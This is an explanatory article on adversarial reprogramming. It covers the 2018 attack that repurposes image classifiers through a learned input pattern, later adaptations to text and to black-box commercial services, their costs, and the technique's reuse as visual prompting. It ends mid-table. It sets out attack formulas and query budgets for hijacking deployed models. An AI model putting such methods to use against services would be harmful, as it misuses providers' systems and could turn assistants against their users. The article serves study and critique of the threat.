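# Adversarial reprogramming as a misuse threat: the attack described by Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein and what became of it

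## What is adversarial reprogramming, and what harm did its authors fear?

Adversarial reprogramming is a technique for making a trained neural network perform a task that its owner never intended. The person using it leaves the network unchanged and alters only its inputs and how its outputs are interpreted. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, all then at Google Brain, described it as a new kind of attack and gave the first demonstrations in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018). They made networks built to name the objects in photographs count squares and read handwritten digits. They feared more serious uses, including stealing computing power and turning digital assistants against their users.

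### Classifiers, adversarial examples and transfer learning

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are mostly weights (numbers that multiply incoming signals) and biases (constants that shift them). Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. A classifier is a network that assigns each input a probability for every label in a fixed list, and the user normally picks the most probable one. The classifiers that matter most here were trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

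An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to cause a model to make a mistake. In a well-known case, a slight change to the pixels of a panda photograph makes a classifier label it "gibbon". Attackers may seek any mistake or a particular wrong label. Researchers had also found single alterations that work on many inputs, such as a printed patch that makes many classifiers output "toaster" when it is in view. Researchers still disagree about why networks are so sensitive. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations, including that small changes add up across layers that behave almost linearly, and that models rely on patterns that go with the right label in the training data but are easy to disturb.

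Transfer learning means using what a network learned on one task to help with another. The usual method, fine-tuning, changes the network's parameters by continuing the training on new data. Another method, which takes less computation, leaves the network unchanged and trains a small classifier on its internal signals. Both methods require access to the network's internals.

Elsayed and colleagues drew on both lines of work, but their attacker wants the model to compute a function rather than produce one chosen output. Someone who wants a cat photograph to be classified as "computer" has already chosen the output, so that kind of attack can't find an answer the attacker doesn't already know. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker needs labelled examples to prepare the attack, but can then submit inputs whose right answers nobody has worked out. The alteration can also be as large and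 obvious as the attacker likes, since the attack does not depend on fooling a human observer.

### The threat model

The attacker in the 2018 paper has white-box access, meaning they know the network's parameters, but they cannot change those parameters and control only the inputs. Knowing the parameters is a strong assumption for a theft of computing time, because anyone who has them could run the network on their own machines. The attack saves money only if the same network also runs on somebody else's machines, as it might when a company deploys a publicly available model. Later attacks worked with black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs.

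The authors compared their attack with two older ideas from computer security. In parasitic computing, one machine gets web servers to work on a mathematical problem by sending them network messages whose routine error check also carries out a step of the calculation. Weird machines are unintended computers inside ordinary software. Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) explain in *Exploit Programming* that an attacker can feed a target crafted data that strings together snippets of its own code, so that the data acts as a program and the snippets as its instructions. Adversarial reprogramming similarly uses a picture as the program, but it is much more confined, because the attacker gains no access to the host computer and everything happens within the network's normal calculation of an output.

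### How the attack works

Let f be the owner's network, which turns an input x into an output f(x) for the original task. The attacker has inputs x̃ of some other kind and wants g(x̃), the answer to the new task. Two more functions bridge the gap. The input map h_f turns x̃ into something the network accepts, and the output map h_g, also called the label mapping, turns the network's label into an answer. The attack succeeds to the extent that

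h_g( f( h_f(x̃) ) ) = g(x̃).

Either map could in principle be elaborate. But an attacker who put enough machinery into them would be solving the new task there, and the network would contribute nothing. Elsayed and colleagues kept both very plain. Their h_g is a fixed table of labels. Their h_f puts a small image in the middle of a large one and fills the rest with a learned pattern, the adversarial program:

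P = tanh(W ⊙ M).

Here W is an array of adjustable numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. M is a mask, 0 where the small image goes and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The function tanh squeezes every value into the range between −1 and 1, which is the range of pixel values these networks expect. If X̃ is the small image padded out to full size, the network receives

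X_adv = X̃ + P.

The same P goes with every input. (The mask is there to make the pictures easier to interpret, and the method does not require it.)

To find the program, the attacker solves

Ŵ = argmin_W [ −log Pr( h_g(y_adv) | X_adv ) + λ‖W‖² ].

In this formula, y_adv is the right answer for a training example of the new task, and h_g is used in reverse to map that answer to the ImageNet label or labels that stand for it. The first term is small when the network gives the desired label a high probability. The second term penalizes large values in W to keep the program from simply fitting the quirks of its training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker calculates how the loss would change with each entry of W, shifts W a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. White-box access matters at this step because the calculation runs backwards through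 the network's parameters, which stay fixed throughout.

Preparing a program took a fair amount of computing. Each counting program needed 60,000 to 100,000 training steps on four graphics processors, and each program for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, needed 300,000 steps on six. Using a finished program takes the attacker almost no computing, because they only have to add a stored pattern, submit the image and look up the label. The attack is therefore a worthwhile way to steal computation only if the attacker has a great many inputs to process.

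### A worked example: counting squares

The simplest new task was to count white squares. Each picture measured 36×36 pixels and held between one and ten squares, placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. The program formed a frame around the picture, making the whole image 299×299 pixels. The picture filled about 1.5% of that area, and the frame had about 264,000 adjustable values.

The authors mapped the first ten ImageNet labels, in order, to counts of one to ten squares. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) lists the labels: tench, goldfish, white shark, tiger shark, hammerhead, electric ray, stingray, cock, hen, ostrich. So "white shark" means three squares and "ostrich" means ten. The labels need no connection to the numbers they stand for. To count the squares in a new picture, the attacker pastes it into the frame, submits the result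 and, if the model returns "white shark", records a count of three.

This would not work on a purely linear model, one that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Write the input as two parts, the picture x̃ and the program θ, and split the weights v to match. The output is then

vᵀx = v_x̃ᵀ x̃ + v_θᵀ θ.

The second term is the same number for every picture. It can tilt the model towards one answer, but it leaves the weights on the picture unchanged, so it doesn't affect the difference between the outputs for two pictures with different numbers of squares. Reprogramming requires the program to interact with the picture, which is possible only if the model is nonlinear. In a typical deep network, a unit passes its signal on only when the sum of its inputs is above a threshold. A program that raises or lowers this sum can determine which units respond to the picture.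 Ordinary adversarial examples depend less on nonlinearity, since attacks built on linear approximations of a network already cause high error rates.

Adding the same pattern to every input amounts to changing the biases in the network's first layer, which are a tiny share of its parameters. Theoretical work may help explain why such a small change can be enough. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved that a network with one hidden layer and fixed random weights can, with high probability, approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough and its biases are trained. In their experiments, they used one set of random weights for seven image-classification tasks and changed only the biases. The result does not directly apply to adversarial reprogramming, because the proof needs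 enormously wide layers and lets every bias vary freely. An adversarial program can set the first-layer biases independently of one another only if the layer has no more units than the input has values.

### The results of 2018

Elsayed and colleagues attacked six ImageNet classifiers with publicly available weights. They tried to make the classifiers count, recognize handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, and classify CIFAR-10 images. Each task has ten possible answers, so guessing would score around 10%. The last column of the table gives the MNIST results for the same six architectures with random weights instead of trained ones.

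| Network | Counting squares | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.53% | 69.11% | 45.39% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.46% | 66.83% | 18.61% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.44% | 67.19% | 11.35% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63% | 95.34% | 62.10% | 10.32% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43% | 96.64% | 63.01% | 17.56% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66% | 94.96% | 58.58% | 93.25% |

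Counting and digit reading worked nearly every time on the trained networks. CIFAR-10 accuracy was much lower, at 58.6 to 69.1%, which is roughly what a plain fully connected network achieves. The digit programs did as well on test images as on the images used to make them, so they had not simply memorised those images.

The authors also scrambled the digits' pixels so that the images were unrecognizable, and accuracy stayed at about 97%. Visual resemblance between digits and photographs therefore cannot explain the effect. The authors could make the programs small or nearly invisible, but this reduced accuracy.

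Adversarial training, a common defence that mixes adversarial examples into the training data, gave almost no protection. When reprogrammed, an Inception V3 network trained this way still classified 97.5% of the digits correctly. This is probably because the defence prepares a network for small changes meant to cause a particular mistake, whereas an adversarial program can be as large as the pixel range allows.

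### Does the network need training at all?

Five of the six untrained networks did poorly, scoring between 10.3 and 45.4% on digits. ResNet V2 50 was the exception at 93.3%, close to the score of its trained counterpart. Elsayed and colleagues took the general pattern as a sign that adversarial programs reuse features the network has already learned. They also acknowledged that untrained networks might fail for other reasons, such as badly scaled weights.

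Later results support the more mundane possibility. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, examined batch normalisation, a kind of layer that rescales signals using a running record of their average and spread. In an untrained network, the record starts at an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the layer does nothing. Englert and Lazić passed one batch of 50 random images through each random network to update these records, then froze everything. Six architectures reprogrammed after this step scored 72.0 to 91.8% on MNIST, with five above 88%.

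The comparison with 2018 is inexact because only some of the architectures are the same and the best scores came from a different input map. That map stretches the digit to full size and blends it into the program at about 4.6% of the mixture. Scores on two harder sets of small images were lower in several cases. Still, someone can reprogram a network to read digits before it has learned anything.

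Englert and Lazić also proved results for a simplified setting, with two-layer networks and a new task whose two classes are opposite corners of a high-dimensional cube, blurred by random flips. For a random network, their program suppresses the hidden units that push the output away from the right answer and leaves the others alone. Expected accuracy approaches 100% as the input size grows, provided that the network is no wider than its input and the task's difficulty stays within certain limits.

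Their other theorem concerns training, and it goes against the 2018 intuition. If such a network trains indefinitely on data whose two classes are cleanly separated in direction, every hidden unit becomes either zero or a scaled copy of one of two patterns. Because the units vary so little, for any label mapping fixed in advance there are new tasks on which no program does much better than chance. The result is idealised, since the training is endless and proceeds in infinitely small steps. Englert and Lazić left for future work the question of whether long training has the same effect in real networks.

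Some experimental evidence suggests that the kind of training matters. Zheng and colleagues ran fourteen reprogramming tasks. AlexNet, an older image classifier, reached 90.1% on MNIST after training on ImageNet but only 21.8% after training on handwritten Chinese digits, even though MNIST also consists of handwritten digits. Untrained, it reached 20.5%. Their explanation is that a single program has to serve all inputs, so it can succeed only if the changes that would most improve the network's answer on each input largely agree. Their measure of this agreement had a 0.98 correlation with accuracy when taken after reprogramming, but no significant correlation when taken beforehand. Englert and Lazić object, with some justice, that a measure available only afterwards is of little use for predicting which networks are vulnerable.

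Work on other kinds of network also suggests that training is not essential. In *Generalizing to Out-of-Sample Degradations via Model Reprogramming* (2024), untrained image-restoration networks gave better results after reprogramming than trained ones. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports non-trivial performance from random networks of the type behind language models, but the researchers trained whole layers around the frozen part, which let them adjust more than a fixed pattern at the input would.

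### The feared harms

The most direct harm that Elsayed and colleagues named was theft of computation. In their example, an attacker reprograms the image classifier of a cloud photo service to solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups, and then opens accounts for sending spam. Beyond theft, they saw a "major danger" that attackers might use the stolen computation for a task that violates the provider's code of ethics.

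The authors also worried about digital assistants on phones, which have access to their users' email, calendars, social media accounts and credit cards. They thought it increasingly plausible that an adversarial image or audio file could reprogram such an assistant, and wrote of assistants being repurposed as "spies or spam bots".

The experiments fall far short of demonstrating most of these harms. They showed that someone who knows an image classifier's parameters can make it do small classification tasks. Reading digits is clearly relevant to CAPTCHAs, but the authors did not try to solve any, nor did they attack a working service or an assistant. The assistant scenario also fits the method least well. In the experiments, the attacker receives the network's label and translates it. A reprogrammed classifier still outputs only labels from its own list, so to spy on someone it would have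 to be part of a system that acts on those labels in a way the attacker can exploit.

The boldest conjecture concerned recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry information from one step to the next. Some of these networks can be Turing complete, or able in principle to carry out any computation. Elsayed and colleagues reasoned that an attacker would then need only inputs that make the network perform a few elementary operations, such as adding one to a counter, subtracting one, and moving its attention elsewhere if the counter is at zero. The attacker could combine these into a very large range of programs, and might steal computation for tasks such as mining cryptocurrency. They ran no experiment on a recurrent network, nor on text, audio or video, and they stated the whole conjecture conditionally. The condition is demanding because Turing completeness describes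 what such a network could compute with suitable weights, and a particular network trained for another purpose may have no inputs that trigger those operations reliably.

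## Could the attack reach text systems and commercial services?

Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed only image classifiers, and only ones whose parameters they knew. Commercial services usually keep their parameters secret, and many process text. Between 2018 and 2020, one group adapted the attack to text and another tried it on image services that customers can only query. Newer models have surpassed the networks these groups attacked, so the accuracies below are a poor guide to current systems. The costs of the attacks are more informative because they depend mainly on how many queries the attacker sends.

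### Replacing words instead of adding a pattern

Adding a learned pattern works on images because pixel values are continuous, so adding 0.1 to a pixel makes it slightly brighter. A text classifier reads tokens, which are words or single characters, and each token has an arbitrary number in a fixed vocabulary. Adding 0.1 to the number for word 512 doesn't produce another word, and word 513 may be unrelated to word 512. The attacker's texts may also contain tokens that the classifier's vocabulary lacks, for instance if the texts are in Arabic and the classifier reads English.

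Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Sequence Classification Neural Networks*, therefore made the program a rule for translating one vocabulary into the other. Their rule chooses a substitute for each token based on that token and the two neighbours on each side. The simplest rule, which gives every token a fixed substitute, did much worse in their tests. A full machine-translation model would be powerful enough, but training and running it would take at least as much computing as a new classifier for the attacker's task, so the attacker would save no computing by reprogramming.

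The rule is a table θ of adjustable numbers, with an entry for each of the k = 5 positions in this window, each token in the attacker's vocabulary and each token in the classifier's vocabulary. To choose the i-th output token, the attacker looks up a row of scores for each of the five tokens in the window and adds the rows together:

h_i = θ[0, t_{i+2}] + θ[1, t_{i+1}] + θ[2, t_i] + θ[3, t_{i−1}] + θ[4, t_{i−2}]

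π_i = softmax(h_i)

Here t_i is the i-th token of the attacker's text, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The attacker draws the output token from π_i. Dummy tokens fill the window where it extends past either end of the text. The label mapping pairs each new answer with its own original label, so the new task can't have more possible answers than the original one.

### Training the table

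With white-box access, the attacker would like to calculate how a small change in θ affects the classifier's answer. Drawing a word gets in the way, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the chosen word as it was and occasionally switches it to a different one. Neekhara and colleagues dealt with this by using the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which replaces the chosen word with a weighted blend of all the words during training. The weight of word n at position i is

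g_i^n = exp( (log π_i^n + r_n) / τ ) / Σ_m exp( (log π_i^m + r_m) / τ ).

The r terms are random noise that simulates the draw, and τ is the temperature. At a high temperature the blend is nearly even, and as τ approaches 0 a single word takes almost all the weight. Because the blend changes smoothly with θ, the attacker can calculate gradients back through the network to the table. The researchers lowered τ from 2 to between 0.1 and 0.5 early in training, so the program soon produced something close to real words.

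For black-box access they assumed that the classifier returns only a label, and they trained the table with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The attacker draws a translation s of a text t, submits it, and records a reward r of +1 if the label maps to the right answer and −1 if it doesn't. The direction in which to change the table is

∇J = E[ r(t, s) ∇ log π(s | t; θ) ],

where J is the average reward. After a right answer, the update makes the same word choices more likely, and after a wrong one it makes them less likely. The calculation needs derivatives of the program but none of the classifier. The price is that each query yields only a right or a wrong. Training took careful tuning, and when the classifier had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the researchers restricted the program to the 1,000 most common. By default they ran 500 passes over the training data, so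 an attacker following the same recipe would submit each training text about 500 times.

### From "Ryoo" to Korean

In one experiment, the original task was to sort English questions by the kind of answer they require, such as a person, a place or a thing. The new task was to tell which of five languages a surname comes from. The program turns the surname "Ryoo", letter by letter, into "white sport substance animal All off". The question classifier labels this string ENTITY, the category for things, and the attacker's label mapping maps ENTITY to Korean, which is correct.

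The string contains words for sports, substances and animals, the sort of thing that entity questions ask about, although it is not a question or even a sentence. Similarly, the method maps Scottish names to the LOCATION category, and its outputs for them contain words such as "world" and "city". The method also makes mistakes. It turns the Polish surname "Maly" into "world attend home abb home is off", which is classified as Scottish.

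Neekhara and colleagues attacked convolutional networks and two kinds of recurrent network, in fifteen combinations of network, original task and new task. Elsayed and colleagues had speculated about recurrent networks of this general type. But the attacks only made the recurrent networks perform new classification tasks, which is far less than running arbitrary programs.

The attacker already has labelled examples and could use them to train a small classifier, so high accuracy alone doesn't make such an attack worthwhile. Neekhara and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer network with the same five-token window, as a baseline that the attack ought to beat. The table compares this baseline with the attacks and with the three full-sized network types trained directly on each task.

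| New task | One-layer network | Black-box attacks | White-box attacks | Full networks trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, five languages | 71.5% | 81.0–93.5% | 97.0–99.7% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Questions | 83.8% | 68.6–95.0% | 95.2–97.6% | 96.7–98.3% |
| Sentiment of Arabic tweets | 74.8% | 73.5–84.0% | 83.5–88.3% | 87.3–88.8% |

Every white-box attack beat the one-layer network, as did the best black-box attack on each task. Three of the fifteen black-box attacks did not, including two of the three on the question task, which scored 68.6% and 71.0%. No black-box attack matched the full networks trained directly on the same task. Those networks were ordinary text classifiers for their time, and an attacker with the labelled data could have trained one without using anyone else's service.

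Neekhara and colleagues concluded that the program exploits what the victim network has learned, partly because reprogramming usually did worse on untrained networks. But there were large exceptions. An untrained convolutional network reached 93.1% on surnames after white-box reprogramming. On the Arabic tweets, two untrained networks built for film reviews scored 84.0 and 84.3%, within three points of their trained counterparts. In those cases much of the accuracy must come from the table, which has ample capacity. The tweets use 955 distinct tokens and the film-review classifier 10,000, so the table has 5 × 955 × 10,000, or about 48 million, entries. For each output token, the attacker has to add up five rows of 10,000 numbers. That is far more arithmetic than a one-layer network needs to choose between two sentiments, so the attack is hard to justify as a way to save computing.

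### Estimating gradients by sending queries

Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, extended image reprogramming to the black-box setting. They wrongly describe the earlier text attack as assuming white-box access. The abstract of the published version of the text attack paper, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2019), covers both settings, and the table above gives the black-box results.

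The program itself is the learned frame that Elsayed and colleagues used. What changes is how the attacker finds it. Let f(W) be the loss, meaning how badly the reprogrammed model does on a batch of training images when the frame has values W. The attacker can't calculate the gradient of f, but can measure f by submitting images and reading the confidence scores that come back. Tsai and colleagues nudge all the values in W at once in a random direction U_j, measure the loss again, and compute

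g_j = d · [ f(W + βU_j) − f(W) ] / β · U_j,

where d is the number of values and β is the size of the nudge, which they set to 0.01. If the loss rises, g_j points along the nudge, and if the loss falls, it points the opposite way. The attacker averages g_j over q random directions and moves W a short step against the average. With q around 25 and well over 100,000 values in the frame, each estimate is very rough, and more directions make it better but cost more queries.

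Each training image needs one query for the current frame and q more for the nudged versions. The total is therefore

queries = iterations × batch size × (q + 1).

With q = 25 and the batch size of 20 that Tsai and colleagues used, each step takes 520 queries. The method also requires the service to return confidence scores, whereas the REINFORCE attack on text can work with labels alone.

They also changed the label mapping, assigning several original labels to each new answer and averaging their probabilities. If tench, goldfish and hammerhead all stand for "autism", the score for autism is the mean of their three probabilities. The attacker can first check which labels the model tends to give each kind of new image and assign those. This raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points over choosing labels at random.

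The hardest of their tests used brain-scan data from 503 people with autism and 531 without. They turned each person's data into a 200×200 picture of how activity in different brain regions correlates, and put it in the middle of the input image. A reprogrammed ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, told the two groups apart with 73.0% accuracy using white-box access and 70.3% using black-box access, so not knowing the network's parameters lowered accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points. Fine-tuning the same network gave 52.9% accuracy.

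Reprogramming beat fine-tuning by 17 points, but fine-tuning was a weak baseline here. Always answering "no autism" would score 51.4% on these data, so the fine-tuned network had learned almost nothing. A better comparison is a model designed for such scans, which reached 70% on a nearly identical set of people, according to the literature review in *An Autoencoder-Based Deep Learning Classifier for Efficient Diagnosis of Autism*. Matching that result with a network trained on everyday photographs is still notable, though the comparison is loose. Dong, Batalle and Deprez (2025), in *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, point out that differences in experimental set-up make results on this database hard to compare.

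### The commercial services

Tsai and colleagues then attacked working services. Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, offered a moderation model that sorts pictures into five categories, such as "gore", "drugs" and "safe". After they reprogrammed it for the autism task, it reached 67.3% accuracy using 23,800 queries, which cost $23.04. By the formula above, that many queries allows only about 46 training steps, or roughly one pass over the 930 training images.

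A two-way classifier with 67% accuracy is better than guessing, but the test set had only 104 people, so chance alone could move the figure by about nine points in either direction. It would be useless for diagnosis. If it were right for 67% of people with autism and 67% of people without, and 1% of the population had autism, only about 2% of the people it flagged would have it. A spammer can tolerate more errors than a doctor, but errors still accumulate when a task requires several correct answers. If a CAPTCHA asks which of nine pictures show a bus, a classifier that gets each picture right 67% of the time, independently of the others, will solve about 3% of the puzzles.

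The same moderation model reached 72.75% on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from 0 (absent) to 4 in photographs of the retina. This can't count as a success until someone establishes how the grades were balanced, even though 72.75% with five possible grades sounds much better than the autism result. The photographs came from a collection in which most eyes are healthy. Kaggle (2019) lists 25,810 of the 35,126 training images as grade 0, or 73.5%, and *A Deep Learning Based Approach for Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share at about 73% for the whole collection of 88,702. Tsai and colleagues used a sample and do not state its balance. If it resembles the full collection, a program that always answered "healthy" would have done slightly better than the reprogrammed service, for free. If they balanced the five grades, 72.75% would be a real achievement. Their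 networks trained from scratch on the same task scored 67.2 to 73.4%, about what one would expect from models that mostly give the most common grade, but this is only a hint that the sample was unbalanced.

The other service was Microsoft Custom Vision, where customers upload labelled images and Microsoft trains a model for them. Tsai and colleagues had it train a traffic-sign classifier, which they then reprogrammed for the autism task with 10,230 queries costing $20.46. They give the accuracy as 69.15% in their text and 67.80% in their table. The lower figure is safer to quote, though the difference hardly matters with a test set this small. The experiment shows that the method works on a hidden model, but it doesn't show why anyone would need it on this service, since a customer who wanted an autism classifier could have uploaded the brain scans directly.

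### Who pays for the computing?

The Clarifai queries cost about $0.001 each and the Microsoft ones $0.002. Training a program is therefore cheap, but the attacker also has to send a query for every image they later want classified. At Clarifai's price, the total bill for N images is about

$23 + $0.001 × N,

which comes to roughly $1,000 for a million images. The provider receives its normal fee for all of them. On a metered service, then, the supposed thief of computing power is a paying customer who uses the model for an unusual purpose.

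Theft is still conceivable where queries are free, as in the photo service that Elsayed and colleagues imagined. But the attacker would have to send thousands of near-identical images without attracting attention, and a provider can analyse an account's queries and ban it, as Zheng, Feng and Xia (2023) illustrate. An attacker could also break into somebody else's account and run up the bill, but that would be just as profitable without reprogramming. Even an attacker who pays could use a service for a task its provider forbids, which was the other worry in 2018. If a moderation service receives a brain scan in a coloured frame, its provider has no obvious way of knowing what the attacker will take the answer "drugs" to mean.

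Training costs also stay low only when the task is easy and the training is short. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, ran the method of Tsai and colleagues on ten image datasets, many with dozens or hundreds of classes, using a stronger ImageNet classifier as a stand-in for the service. The method took 1.7 billion queries and averaged 20.4% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for white-box reprogramming. At Clarifai's 2020 price, those queries would have cost about $1.7 million.

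Zhang and colleagues also ran tests with commercial services. The task was to sort satellite photographs into ten classes after training on 160 labelled examples. On Clarifai, the 2020 method reached 68.1% for $48.10, of which $9.70 went on classifying the 8,100 test images. Their own method sends each training image to the service once, uses the replies to prepare a freely available network on the user's computer, and reprograms that network instead. It reached 83.2% for $0.20, and classifying the test images added no charge. In a related test, they adapted a free network to the same task without contacting any service and got 80.1%, so anyone able to run such a network has little reason to reprogram Clarifai's.

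The method did not improve results on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. Asking the model to classify the photographs gave 59.4%, and reprogramming it gave 59.1% after $57.60 of training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's robustness. When GPT-4o was shown a flower with a learned pattern on it, its response mentioned the pattern but still identified the flower's main features. The way they measured confidence may also have contributed. They had to ask GPT-4o to write a score for each class, and such scores may be too coarse to register small changes. Most users have no need to reprogram a model that accepts instructions, because it will attempt a new task on request.

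Tsai and colleagues kept the word "adversarial" in the name of their method, but they had little interest in theft and presented it as a way to get good results from scarce medical data. Chen, then at IBM Research, told TechTalks that the method should be "a strong baseline for transfer learning" (*How to trick deep learning algorithms into doing new things*, 2020).

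## How did an attack become a way of adapting models?

Tsai, Chen and Ho started from an attack and found a legitimate use for it. Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) arrived at the same technique from work on language models, at first without noticing the attack. People had learned to steer language models by wording their requests well, and researchers had then replaced the words with learned numbers, a method called prompt tuning. In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng's group asked whether pixels could be used to steer image models in the same way.

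After the first version of a paper by Bahng and colleagues appeared, Seong Joon Oh and several Twitter users pointed out its link to adversarial reprogramming. Bahng's team withdrew their claim to a new method and wrote that the input change in the attack "essentially acts as a visual prompt". A visual prompt is a learned pattern, added to or around an image, that makes a frozen model (one whose parameters stay unchanged) perform a new task. Researchers who use the technique openly also call it model reprogramming.

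### From the 2018 frame to the visual prompt

As in the attack, the user learns one pattern for all images and leaves the network unchanged. The attack put a frame around a small picture, while Bahng and colleagues resized every picture to the full 224×224 pixels that their models take as input and added a 30-pixel border pattern on top of it. The pattern has 69,840 adjustable values, which are trained to maximize P(y | x + v), the probability of the right answer y for image x with pattern v added.

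The bigger change is in how the user reads the outputs. For three ordinary image classifiers, Bahng and colleagues kept the arbitrary label mapping of 2018. Their fourth model was CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns a picture and a sentence into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. To classify a satellite photograph, the user writes "This is a photo of a forest", "This is a photo of a river" and so on, and picks the sentence that matches best. The user no longer has to assign arbitrary meanings to labels, such as "white shark" for three. But CLIP can also attempt the task this way before anyone trains a pattern, so the pattern improves an ability the model already has.

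The table gives average accuracy on twelve datasets, including pets, food, textures, satellite photographs and house numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the frozen model's internal signals.

| Model | Text labels alone | Visual prompt | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.2% | 78.2% | 83.1% | 86.9% |
| ResNeXt (Instagram photographs) | – | 32.4% | 71.7% | 83.2% |
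| BiT-M (a larger ImageNet collection) | – | 32.6% | 72.6% | 84.6% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | – | 25.7% | 72.5% | 84.3% |

More than four-fifths of the 24-point gain on CLIP comes from four datasets on which text labels alone did badly: house numbers, two sets of aerial or satellite images, and a test of counting objects in computer-drawn scenes. Accuracy on house numbers rose from 5.1% to 88.4%. On the other eight datasets the average gain was under 6 points, and the linear probe beat the visual prompt on all eight.

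On the vision-only models, prompting trailed the linear probe by about 40 points or more. The arbitrary labels probably explain part of this gap. In a small test with ResNet-50, Bahng and colleagues trained a prompt to tell cats from dogs. It reached 100% accuracy when "dog" corresponded to a dog label such as "chihuahua", and 62.5% when they swapped the labels. Photographs of cats, unlike images of white squares, already push a network strongly toward particular labels, and the prompt has to overcome this.

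Prompting sometimes did better than the other methods when the test images came from a new source. On tissue samples from hospitals absent from the training data, prompted CLIP scored 89.8%, against 84.9% for the linear probe and 83.3% for fine-tuning. Bahng and colleagues suggest that a frozen model is less likely to pick up quirks of the data used to adapt it. Across three datasets with test images from new sources, however, prompting had the lowest average of the three methods, at 58.1%.

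### Better label mappings

One way to improve on these results is to read the outputs better. A label mapping can take the form of a table of weights ω, which gives each new answer t the score

score(t) = Σ_s ω_ts p_s,

where p_s is the model's output for original label s. In the 2018 mapping, each new answer has a weight of 1 on an arbitrary label and 0 on the rest. Frequency-based mapping, the improvement by Tsai and colleagues, follows the labels that the model tends to give each new class. Iterative mapping repeats this choice during training, because the changing pattern also changes the model's responses. Bayesian mapping fills the whole table with fractions, estimated from how often each original label occurs with each new answer.

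Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, collected results for ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier, with a trained frame. Average accuracy over twelve datasets was 27.2% with random mapping, 37.2% with frequency-based mapping, 40.6% with iterative mapping and 45.3% with Bayesian mapping. A refined Bayesian version reached 46.7%. Training the mapping table by gradient descent together with the frame gave 56.3%, about twice the accuracy of random mapping with the same network and kind of frame.

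### Better prompts

Other researchers worked on the pattern itself. Oh, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *BlackVIP*, wanted to adapt commercial models that customers can only query. They replaced the single pattern with a small network, the Coordinator, that produces a different pattern for each image. Most of the Coordinator is a frozen, publicly available encoder, which leaves about 9,000 values to train instead of about 69,000. Like Tsai and colleagues, they estimate gradients by nudging the values, here called φ, in a random direction Δ, but they also measure the loss L for the opposite nudge:

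g = [ L(φ + cΔ) − L(φ − cΔ) ] / (2c) · Δ⁻¹.

Here c is the size of the nudge, and Δ⁻¹ is Δ with each entry replaced by its reciprocal. Each estimate needs two queries per training image, compared with 26 in the setting Tsai and colleagues used. Oh and colleagues also correct the estimate with a momentum term to speed up training.

The user now has to run their own network on every image, even after training. This is no obstacle for a customer who wants better accuracy, but it makes little sense for someone trying to steal computing power. The purpose has also changed. In 2018 the provider was the potential victim, but Oh and colleagues treat the provider's secrecy as a practical difficulty for its users.

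Newer methods for CLIP describe each class with many sentences, for example about its shape or colour. In *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that a single frame tends to favour descriptions that match easily, even if they don't separate the classes. Artichokes and globe thistles, for instance, are both round and spiky. Cai and colleagues therefore trained a separate frame for each group of descriptions and weighted each description by how often it matched training images of its class. With 16 training images per class, their method averaged 80.1% on eleven datasets, compared with 74.4% for the method of Bahng and colleagues and 76.5% for a frame around the picture, as in the 2018 attack.

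Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Prompting Reimagined*, moved the pattern inside the network, adding it to the signals between layers. On 19 datasets, these "activation prompts" averaged 80.5% with a ResNet-101 and 89.2% with a large vision transformer, compared with 76.0% and 87.5% for patterns in the pixels. Full fine-tuning reached 91.7% and 92.3%. Training pixel prompts on the ResNet took 12.2 GB of memory, more than the 10.3 GB for full fine-tuning, whereas activation prompts took 6.3 GB. But activation prompts require access to the network's inner layers, so they can't work on a service that accepts only images.

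### How much does the pattern still contribute?

The strongest recent result for a trained visual prompt on CLIP comes largely from correcting the model's class scores. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one frame and a learned table E of corrections between classes. If f is the row of class scores, the final scores are f(I + E), where I leaves the scores unchanged and E starts at zero. Evidence for one aircraft model can thus lower the score of a similar one. The next table compares this method, RVP, with other ways of adapting the same version of CLIP from 16 images per class. The last column leaves out EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs.

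| Method | What the user trains | All eleven datasets | EuroSAT | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
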